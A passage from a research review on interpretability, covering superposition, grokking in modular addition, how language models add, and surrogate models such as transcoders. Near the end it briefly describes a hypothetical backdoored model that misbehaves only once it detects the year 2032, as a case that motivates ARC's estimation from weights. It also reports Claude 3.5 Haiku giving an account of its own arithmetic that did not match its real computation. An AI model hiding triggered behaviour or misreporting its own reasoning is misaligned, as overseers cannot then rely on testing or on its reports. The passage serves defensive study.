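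The agreement on the loss is better evidence than the agreement on the overlaps. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, because sums of random terms tend to cancel, so the overlaps are weak evidence of what the models learned. The loss figures are also limited, because wider models are usually deeper too, and the toy model has no layers for processing text. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers balance width and depth so that both sources of loss shrink at similar rates, but they have no formula for the effect of depth. They also don't know why language models end up with strong superposition when ordinary weight decay should discourage it.

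### Explanations from data and tasks

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead explains scaling laws by the skills there are to learn. It assumes that these skills are separate and that a network learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, so does the loss. The mathematics is the same as for a network with little superposition, with skills in place of features. To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills, and tentatively found frequencies that fit the measured scaling law.

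The two accounts conflict when they apply to the same units. Words in ordinary text have an α close to 1, and for that value the model of separate skills predicts an exponent of zero, so extra size would bring no power-law improvement. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) calls this a clear disagreement with observation. But skill frequencies may decline more steeply than word frequencies, which would remove the problem. The dispute therefore depends partly on which units are counted, and no one has an independent list of skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a broader model, in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, and includes the skills model as a limiting case.

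*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains the exponents by the statistics of the text. If this is right, different kinds of text could produce different exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that all current models share the same exponents and that data and design change only the constant factors. Training similar networks on very different texts would help to decide between these proposals, as long as the experimenters varied width, depth and the amount of data separately. The explanations could also be right about different things, since superposition concerns the width of a network, while the statistics of text may matter more for how much data it needs.

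### Correlated features

All these calculations with overlapping directions assume that features occur independently, which is false for language, where "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Elhage and colleagues had already tried features that always appear in pairs. Their networks placed the two features at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. With still less room, the networks used a single direction to store only what the two had in common.

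In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same toy model on real text. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most common words, excluding words like "the", appeared in a Wikipedia passage. They found that interference often helps. When "December" is active, "Christmas" is more likely to appear too, so a small positive signal for "Christmas" makes the output more accurate.

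Suppose that the features are the 12 months of an idealised year, and that their values, measured from their averages, rise and fall as a smooth wave around the calendar. A network can store them without error in two dimensions by arranging their directions in a circle. The squared length of each direction is 1/6, so each month's own value contributes one sixth of its output and the other months contribute the remaining five sixths. In the pentagon, the network had to suppress such contributions from other features.

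The circle also uses much smaller weights. The squared lengths of the 12 directions add up to 2, compared with about 12 if each had length 1. Weight decay therefore favours this solution when features are correlated. In the experiments with Wikipedia text, words with related meanings formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. The clusters and the circle of months resemble what researchers have found in real language models. The toy model with independent features had not explained either of them.

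Prieto and colleagues also found that the same data can produce quite different arrangements, depending on how many dimensions the network has. They trained networks on 12 artificial features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they still formed opposite pairs, as in the original work of Elhage and colleagues. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

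Correlations between features also make the result of training more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between features in ten networks trained from different random starts. For six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' angles was 0.18 when the features were independent and 0.92 when all of them were correlated. When features are independent, the data doesn't determine which ones should be neighbours in a pentagon, so their order varies between networks.

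Some of the overlap in a real language model probably reduces the loss, which complicates the scaling argument of Liu and colleagues, who treat every squared overlap as an error. A 1/m law could still hold for the overlap that increases the loss, but the geometry of independent features does not guarantee it.

Curved arrangements also cast doubt on the idea that a feature is a direction. An autoencoder might describe the circle of months with 12 features, one for each month. The network may instead be using a single quantity, the time of year, which needs two dimensions and so has no single direction. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that record a value. The toy model cannot show which description fits a trained network, because its designers choose the features before training.

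## Modular addition, from a small network to language models

Researchers almost completely understand one small network trained to do modular addition, including the features it uses. Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock, p is 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on such tasks soon get all their training examples right but do badly on the rest. Long after training seems to have finished, they quickly become accurate on examples they have never seen. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

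In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. It quickly memorised the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 steps. Memorised answers don't help with new pairs, so by then the network must have learned a rule.

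### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the weights. The network places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The frequency k, a whole number, sets the angle between consecutive numbers. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of a + b, and since a full turn leads back to the same point, a + b lands on the same point as its remainder after division by p.

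The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it cannot simply add the angles. It combines them through the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

where x and y are the angles of a and b. A similar identity then compares the result with every possible answer c and gives it the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are as follows.

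| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 the score peaks at 1, the right answer, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score only somewhat lower. Each frequency has different wrong answers that score close to the right one, so adding the scores makes the right answer stand out. This matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, and a little noise could push it above the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

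### How good is the evidence?

Fourier analysis splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. For numbers modulo 113 there are 56 frequencies, and random weights would contain all of them in similar amounts. This network's embedding contained only six in substantial amounts, and the later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The team also examined the later stages of the network, because finding a periodic embedding doesn't establish how the network uses it. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from products of sines and cosines at one frequency. The network produces more than 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. Five cosines of the form given above explained 95 per cent of the variation in these scores.

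The most convincing tests removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had slightly hurt its performance. Another test blocked the ten directions, two per frequency, through which the neurons pass sines and cosines to the output. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

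### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the rule, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training, using two measures of progress. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the rule develops. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those five frequencies, and it rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers.

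During the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about step 9,400, the ordinary losses hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall because the network was replacing memorised answers with the rule. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last phase, which lasted until about step 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. The weak pattern in a deep linear network also grows for a long time before it affects the loss, but nothing has to be removed first.

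Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have calculated them during its first training run. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will happen. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the network as a memorising part and a generalising part, but the claim that only these two parts affect the loss is a hypothesis.

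Grokking does not always require weight decay. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. But Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used a simpler network and squared error, and got grokking from plain gradient descent with no such restraint. In that setup, weight decay only made grokking happen sooner and with less training data.

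### Weights from a formula

Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the problem without any training. His network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their input. The weights into each neuron follow one cosine wave for the first number n and another for the second number m, with the same frequency k but different starting points, or phases, φ₁ and φ₂. If A and B are the resulting angles, the neuron computes

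(cos A + cos B)² = cos² A + cos² B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

so squaring provides the cosine of the sum. The weights from the neuron to the possible answers q follow a third wave with phase φ₃. Multiplying the two waves gives, among other terms,

½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random for each neuron and sets φ₃ to their sum. The phases then drop out of this term, so it is largest at the answer n + m for all N neurons. The phases remain random in the other terms, so those terms mostly cancel when the neurons are added up. The total for the right answer is about N/2, while the unwanted contributions are roughly √N. With 100 neurons that is 50 against 10, and with 10,000 it is 5,000 against 100.

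Gromov then trained networks of the same design and found that their weights were periodic, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ close to zero for most neurons, as the formula requires. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the formula to reach perfect accuracy, because training adjusts the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would with random phases. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers and again finds similar weights in trained networks.

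A formula that works doesn't rule out other solutions. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates, comes closer to doing so. It covers two-layer networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons whose weights give the largest possible margin. The margin is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. In every such network, each neuron has a single frequency, its phases obey Gromov's condition, and the network as a whole uses every frequency. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only 5 of its 56 frequencies, so the theorem does not describe it.

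Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication, although his network could learn it. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that modular multiplication is closely related to modular addition when p is prime. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 6. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying therefore means adding exponents modulo 6, and only zero needs separate treatment. For the function n³ + nm² + m, by contrast, accuracy on new pairs never rose above 1 per cent, even with 90 per cent of all pairs in the training set. Gromov did not know how to predict which functions a network would learn.

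His formula describes the network only at the end of training. He suspected that the course of training might also be solvable for such a simple network, which is why *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) focuses on a related problem.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks often use different methods for the same task, so one small network cannot always stand for a whole class. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the role of attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions in the input. Networks with ordinary attention mostly used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the clock. Networks whose attention always gave both numbers the same weight used another method, the pizza.

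Both methods begin with numbers on a circle. The clock then needs products of the two inputs, which attention can supply. The pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. Its direction from the centre is half the angle of a + b, or exactly opposite. The network doubles this angle using the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

which also removes the ambiguity between opposite directions. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, because |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The resulting score is

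|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which has nothing to do with the answer. Take two sums that both equal 1 modulo 7, with k = 1:

| | Clock: right answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

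On the circle, 2 and 6 are nearly opposite, so their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A network can compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of a pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

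Testing whether the scores depend on a − b distinguishes the clock method from the pizza method. For single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. Without the pizza formula for comparison, a 75 per cent fit might have looked like decent support for the clock. Fourier analysis of the embedding alone could not have distinguished the methods, because both put the numbers on circles.

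Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. One-layer networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once, on different circles. Among the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly, only 34 per cent had circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The threshold for counting an embedding as circular was strict, so some of the others may have been partly circular. But some had the numbers arranged along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

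This is the kind of degeneracy that Prinz and colleagues found in the lobster's pyloric circuit, except that here even the method differs. The analysis of Nanda and colleagues still holds for the network they studied, and they found broadly similar results in other networks of their own. But a new network trained on the same sums may not use the clock. The advice to look for periodic structure seems to carry over better. In 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* found such structure in a quite different system, a network that produces pictures by removing noise from them. Trained on modular addition with pictures of numbers, the network grokked the task and used periodic features and the same trigonometric identities.

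Knowing the mechanism also lets researchers predict the effects of changing the network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* argues that a network memorises first because its design allows non-periodic solutions. It therefore predicts that limiting the lengths of the network's internal vectors, or making the network treat both inputs alike, will remove the long memorisation phase. In experiments, these changes did speed up learning on addition, and the paper then tested whether they would do the same for multiplication.

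### Helices in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Ordinary sums have no fixed modulus, but their last digits follow modular addition with p = 10. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock in three open models with six to eight billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models add numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent, respectively.

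Fourier analysis of how GPT-J represents numbers showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they call this nine-value description of each number a generalised helix.

The sum 36 + 59 shows how such a representation could work. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees. The two numbers lie at 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. An error of 10 degrees would shift the result by almost 3 on the period-100 circle but by less than a third on the period-10 circle. The long period therefore gives the approximate size of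 the sum, which the short period makes precise by fixing the last digit.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and ran GPT-J on the result. They then replaced its internal representation of the new number with the helix formula's version of the original number, and measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. GPT-J's own representation of the original number raised the score by 8.34 on average, and the helix raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect.

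Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention in the middle layers copies the helices for a and b to the last position, layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. But the researchers could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated the corresponding step in the small network either. The evidence for the clock is therefore good for the inputs and outputs but indirect for the step between them, which distinguishes a clock from a pizza. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and the helix did worse than the statistical summary on division, multiplication and a simple equation.

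### Or a collection of rules of thumb?

Three months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion from an overlapping set of models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama3. They studied all four basic operations, using numbers up to 1,000 in the smaller Llama. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each later layer were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

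Many of these neurons follow recognisable rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond, for example, when a number is even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types like these, which they call heuristics. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems.

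When the model got a sum wrong, the neurons for the relevant rules added less to the score of the correct answer than when it got a sum right. Errors usually didn't come from a lack of relevant rules, since wrong answers had slightly more of these neurons than right ones.

The course of training also differs from the small network's. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues followed the neurons from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they replaced an older method. An early phase of memorisation could have ended before step 23,000, but nothing in the later checkpoints resembles grokking.

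The two teams disagree less about the evidence than about how to describe it. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, so one team can count it as a rule of thumb and the other as part of a helix. Switching neurons off does not distinguish the two accounts, because removing neurons that peak at even numbers should make the model worse at sums with even numbers on either account. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as one part of a larger mechanism. The main dispute is whether a single trigonometric calculation combines these features or many separate rules do, and neither study settles it. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the calculation, while Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of rule by eye, which they acknowledge as a source of bias. The difference in scope may also matter, since the helix account worked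 best on addition and the rules had to cover division too.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, computes 36 + 59. They studied a surrogate that replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then checked their conclusions in the model itself.

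They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and gets about 92. The other handles only the last digits. It includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the right result.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no sums. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the label correctly describes what the feature does, because the team intervened in the original model and could predict the new last digit.

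When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. But Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used the same two paths to get 95. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to give explanations through different processes, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it does arithmetic.

The two paths resemble the short and long periods of the helix. They would also fit among the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues describe, some of which concern ranges of results. The feature for 6 and 9 is harder to reconcile with a clock, because it works like an entry in an addition table, whereas a clock handles all pairs of digits with one formula. But the surrogate may have contributed to this picture. A surrogate made of rarely active features could divide one smooth rotation into many table entries,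 much as an autoencoder can describe the circle of months with twelve separate features. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may just add differently from GPT-J. To find out, someone would have to apply both methods to the same model.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present mostly the successes. All the language models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier. The two studies of open models used only numbers that fit in a single token. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, so it needs further steps to combine them, and such a model might use a method closer to the way people add on paper.

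## Simplified copies of trained systems

Lindsey and colleagues traced sums through a surrogate of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The surrogate was fitted to the model's activations, not derived from a theory of how networks add. A column model of the atmosphere, by contrast, starts from the physics of radiation and rising air.

*Learning from learning machines* (2021) calls a surrogate "a model of a model". According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), almost any machine-learning method can produce one, including neural networks and collections of decision trees. A surrogate of a simulation gives results quickly but does not explain them. Silverman et al. (2020), in *Situating Agent-Based Modelling in Population Health Research*, do not require surrogates to be interpretable when using them to explore the settings of health simulations in which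 many simulated people follow their own rules. They argue that someone who wants to explain a result should study the simulation itself.

### Testing an emulator of cosmic structure

Cosmologists use N-body simulations to study how gravity gathered nearly uniform matter into clumps and left empty regions between them. These simulations move millions of particles or more through thousands of time steps. In *Simple lessons from complex learning*, Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to skip the steps. The network takes a rough forecast, in which every particle keeps moving in a straight line, and predicts each particle's final position in the full simulation. A second network predicts the velocities.

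The team trained the networks on 180 simulations with 134 million particles each and tested them on ten others. The errors were a few per cent down to distances of about five million light years. A fast approximate simulation method called COLA took about as long as the networks and was much less accurate at small distances. The networks can therefore quickly and accurately predict what a new starting arrangement will turn into, but they give only positions and velocities, without explaining why a clump formed in one place and not another. All the simulations used the same cosmological parameters, such as the share of matter in the universe, so the test did not cover other values.

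Jamieson and colleagues then tested the emulator on problems that people can solve on paper. These problems looked nothing like the training simulations, which all started from random ripples.

One test case was a uniform sphere slightly denser than its surroundings. Each particle is pulled only by the matter closer to the centre, so a single equation for the density replaces the millions of particles. In a universe containing only matter, for example, a sphere that the simplest approximation puts at 2.06 times the average density is actually about 5.6 times as dense as average. The team tried 24 spheres, some denser and some emptier than average. The emulator closely matched the exact solution for moderate density contrasts and was slightly off for extreme ones. Most of that error came from the sphere's sharp edge, which the emulator blurred. The agreement improved when the team excluded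 the outer fifth of the radius from the density measurement.

Another test used a single wave that pushes particles back and forth along its own direction. In the exact solution, such a wave keeps its shape while its amplitude grows. The emulator predicted the amplitude of the longest waves to within 1 per cent. For short waves, comparison with the exact solution showed that the full simulation makes them grow too slowly because it has too few particles per wavelength. Some of the emulator's answers were closer to the exact solution than the simulation's were. But the emulator also produced overtones, waves at multiples of the original frequency, which the exact solution does not contain. They arise because a simulation represents smooth matter by separate particles. The emulator had learned some of the simulation's errors along with the physics, and comparing it only with the simulation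 could not have distinguished the two.

For two waves at an angle θ to each other, theory predicts new waves whose strength includes the factor sin²θ, so parallel waves do not interact. The emulator reproduced the new waves well over a range of sizes, but made them too weak when one of the original waves was longer than the region the network can process at once.

It failed completely on waves that push particles sideways. The equations for the amplitude A of the two kinds of wave show why they behave differently:

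A″ + hA′ = (3/2)ΩA  (along the wave)

A″ + hA′ = 0  (sideways)

The primes are rates of change as the universe expands, h describes how the expansion slows the motion, and Ω is the share of matter. A wave that pushes particles along its own direction bunches them together, and the extra gravity of the bunches makes the wave grow. A wave that pushes them sideways leaves the density unchanged, so gravity does not amplify it and the motion dies away, but the emulator predicted that these waves would grow exactly like the others.

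Jamieson and colleagues conclude from the successful tests that the network has inferred general physical principles. Its failure on sideways waves limits that conclusion, because the same law of gravity governs both kinds of wave. The network seems to have learned how one family of waves grows and interacts rather than the law itself. This matters little for cosmology, since sideways waves fade early and simulations normally leave them out. But nothing in the emulator's output showed that it was wrong, whereas anyone with the two equations could have predicted the failure.

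### Decision trees as copies of networks

Surrogates of trained networks are often designed for people to read. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and each branch ends in an answer. A rule list pairs conditions with answers and gives the answer for the first condition that holds. To copy a network, researchers run it on many inputs and fit the tree or list to the network's answers, including the wrong ones. They usually score the copy by the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network.

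In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), the philosopher Andrés Páez compares simplified copies, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, to the toy models used in science. These copies can give a non-expert an overall grasp of an opaque model by showing which inputs matter most and how they affect the output. But they represent another model, whereas a scientist's toy model represents something in the world, and Páez argues that existing theories of understanding do not easily cover this case.

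A network can be run on as many inputs as needed, so its copy is easier to check than a toy model of the climate. But climate scientists have reasons from physics to believe in a toy model's mechanism, while the only evidence for a decision tree is usually its agreement with the network. Suppose a network approves loans according to an applicant's income, which it calculates from bank records. The copy may use only a few simple inputs, including the applicant's district. If 95 per cent of the people in one district have high incomes and 95 per cent of everyone else has low ones, the rule "approve applicants from that district" agrees with the network 95 per cent of the time. Yet the rule would reject a high-income applicant who moved out of the district, while the network would still approve the loan.

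### Replacing parts of a language model

A copy can follow a network more closely if it keeps some of the original components. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method behind the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each block of a transformer has an attention step and a small feedforward network, called an MLP. The researchers build a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder converts the activations that enter each MLP into features that are mostly zero, and uses these to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The features affect one another linearly when the attention patterns are held fixed, so researchers can draw a graph of which features contributed to an answer.

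Knowledge Atlas' summary, *Circuit Tracing*, reports that the largest transcoder in the paper gave a replacement model whose most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. Errors accumulate across layers, so the match can be low even if each layer is copied well. If each of 18 copied layers independently had a 96 per cent chance of leaving the prediction unchanged, the prediction would stay the same only 48 per cent of the time.

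Researchers can remove the mismatch for a single prompt with a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this model adds back the difference between the transcoder's output and the output it replaces. It gives the original model's answer by construction, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The added difference also contains whatever the features failed to explain. Lindsey and colleagues had better evidence when they changed a feature in the original model and its answer ended in the digit they expected.

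Even if a simplified copy matched the original's outputs perfectly, it might compute them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports experiments on a toy network whose mechanism the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced the network's multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs. In a post about the result, the researchers attribute this to the sparsity penalty, the part of the training loss that rewards having few active features.

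A smaller case shows how the penalty can do this. Suppose a network's first layer computes whether inputs a and b are both on, and its second layer combines the result with a third input, c. A faithful transcoder has one feature for each step, and both are active when all three inputs are on. A shallow transcoder instead has two features in the first layer, one for "a and b without c" and one for "a, b and c", and the second feature supplies the outputs of both layers directly. The shallow transcoder gives the right outputs for all eight combinations of inputs. Across those combinations, its features are active twice in total, compared with three times for the faithful transcoder, so the penalty favours the wrong explanation. Blocking the first step in the real network removes the final output, but the shallow transcoder predicts that the output will remain.

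Georg Lange made a related point in the online discussion of the result. One system may multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in schools, but they will agree on every product, including those new to both.

A transcoder can also memorise an input that the original network does not. In a toy experiment from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the inputs were random and mostly zero, except for one recurring input whose first three values were 1. The transcoder developed a single feature that detected this input and produced the whole output for it. This feature would correctly describe a network that had memorised the input, but the network in the experiment had not.

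### Copies that match only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) give a detailed warning about simplified copies in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, simplified them with common interpretability tools, and checked how often the simplified versions still agreed with the originals on new kinds of input.

Friedman and colleagues first trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order. For example, after an opening round bracket and a complete pair of square brackets, the next closing bracket has to be round. The number of brackets still open is the nesting depth. The training set had 200,000 sequences, with 20 types of bracket and depths of up to 10. The trained networks appeared to work much like a procedure people had written for the task. The first layer computes the depth at each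 position, and the second uses it to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

The networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. Accuracy here means choosing the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket is at least ten positions back.

Attention decides where to look by comparing lists of numbers, and the researchers simplified the comparison in the second layer in three ways:

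- They kept only the few directions along which these lists varied most, a method called singular value decomposition.
- They sorted the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the network attend only to the position with the highest score, where it would normally spread its attention.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training sequences. The third needs no data.

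A version with just four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but often disagreed with it on new ones, where the original was still almost always right. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. A version with eight directions failed on some sequences with depths of 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly, so someone who trusted these copies would have underestimated the network.

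The third simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deep nesting, because it no longer spread attention over several brackets, which was one of the original's weaknesses. It passed every test except the one on depth, and relying on it would have made the network look more reliable than it was.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified lists keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. The coarse information may be enough for ordinary sequences. If one direction records odd or even with a standard deviation of 10, and another separates the exact depths with a standard deviation of 1, the first accounts for 100/101, or 99 per cent, of the variation. A simplified copy that keeps only the first direction could therefore lose information the network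 needs for harder cases.

The second task, predicting the next character in Java functions, was closer to real use. It used larger networks, with four layers and four attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel) in each layer. The researchers simplified one head at a time and measured agreement with the original network only on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It was no lower on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next.

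The largest gaps appeared when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. After the team reduced one head to 16 directions, agreement on repeated names fell to 75 per cent for Java and to as little as 61 per cent for the other languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Agreement on spaces and keywords varied much less between languages, probably because neighbouring characters are usually enough to predict them.

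Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs, including deeper nesting, will help in some cases. It cannot help with a feature that is important but varies little, because the method will drop it again. They therefore mainly advise testing every simplification on inputs unlike those used to make it. They compare the problem to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids and so could not have revealed that some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background.

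The networks in the study were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could widen the gaps.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) gives an example of such testing with a surrogate fitted to a language model's answers. Simulating 17 language-model agents for 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the model. The surrogate instead predicts whether an agent will move back, stay put or advance from the distribution of the other agents. For one way of describing the group to the agents, it correctly predicted that an agent would stay put when the others were spread symmetrically. In situations taken from real group runs, it again predicted staying put, but the language model moved. The researchers then gave the surrogate inputs that distinguished the two situations, stopped adjusting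 it, and tested it on 44 new runs.

### Estimating a network's average output from its weights

Testing on new inputs helps only if someone thinks of the right ones. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the safety of advanced AI, gives an example in *Low probability estimation* (2025). A model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and tests on present-day inputs would never reveal the change in behavior.

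The Alignment Research Center is trying to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. If a network's output is 1 when it does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise, its average output is the probability of a catastrophe. The usual way to estimate this average is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs, but this is impractical for very rare events. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew how the conditions combine could estimate each condition's probability separately with a million runs and multiply the results.

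The post proposes a "matching sampling principle". For any network design, there should be a method that estimates the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. The method may use an explanation of the particular network that is up to about as long as its list of weights.

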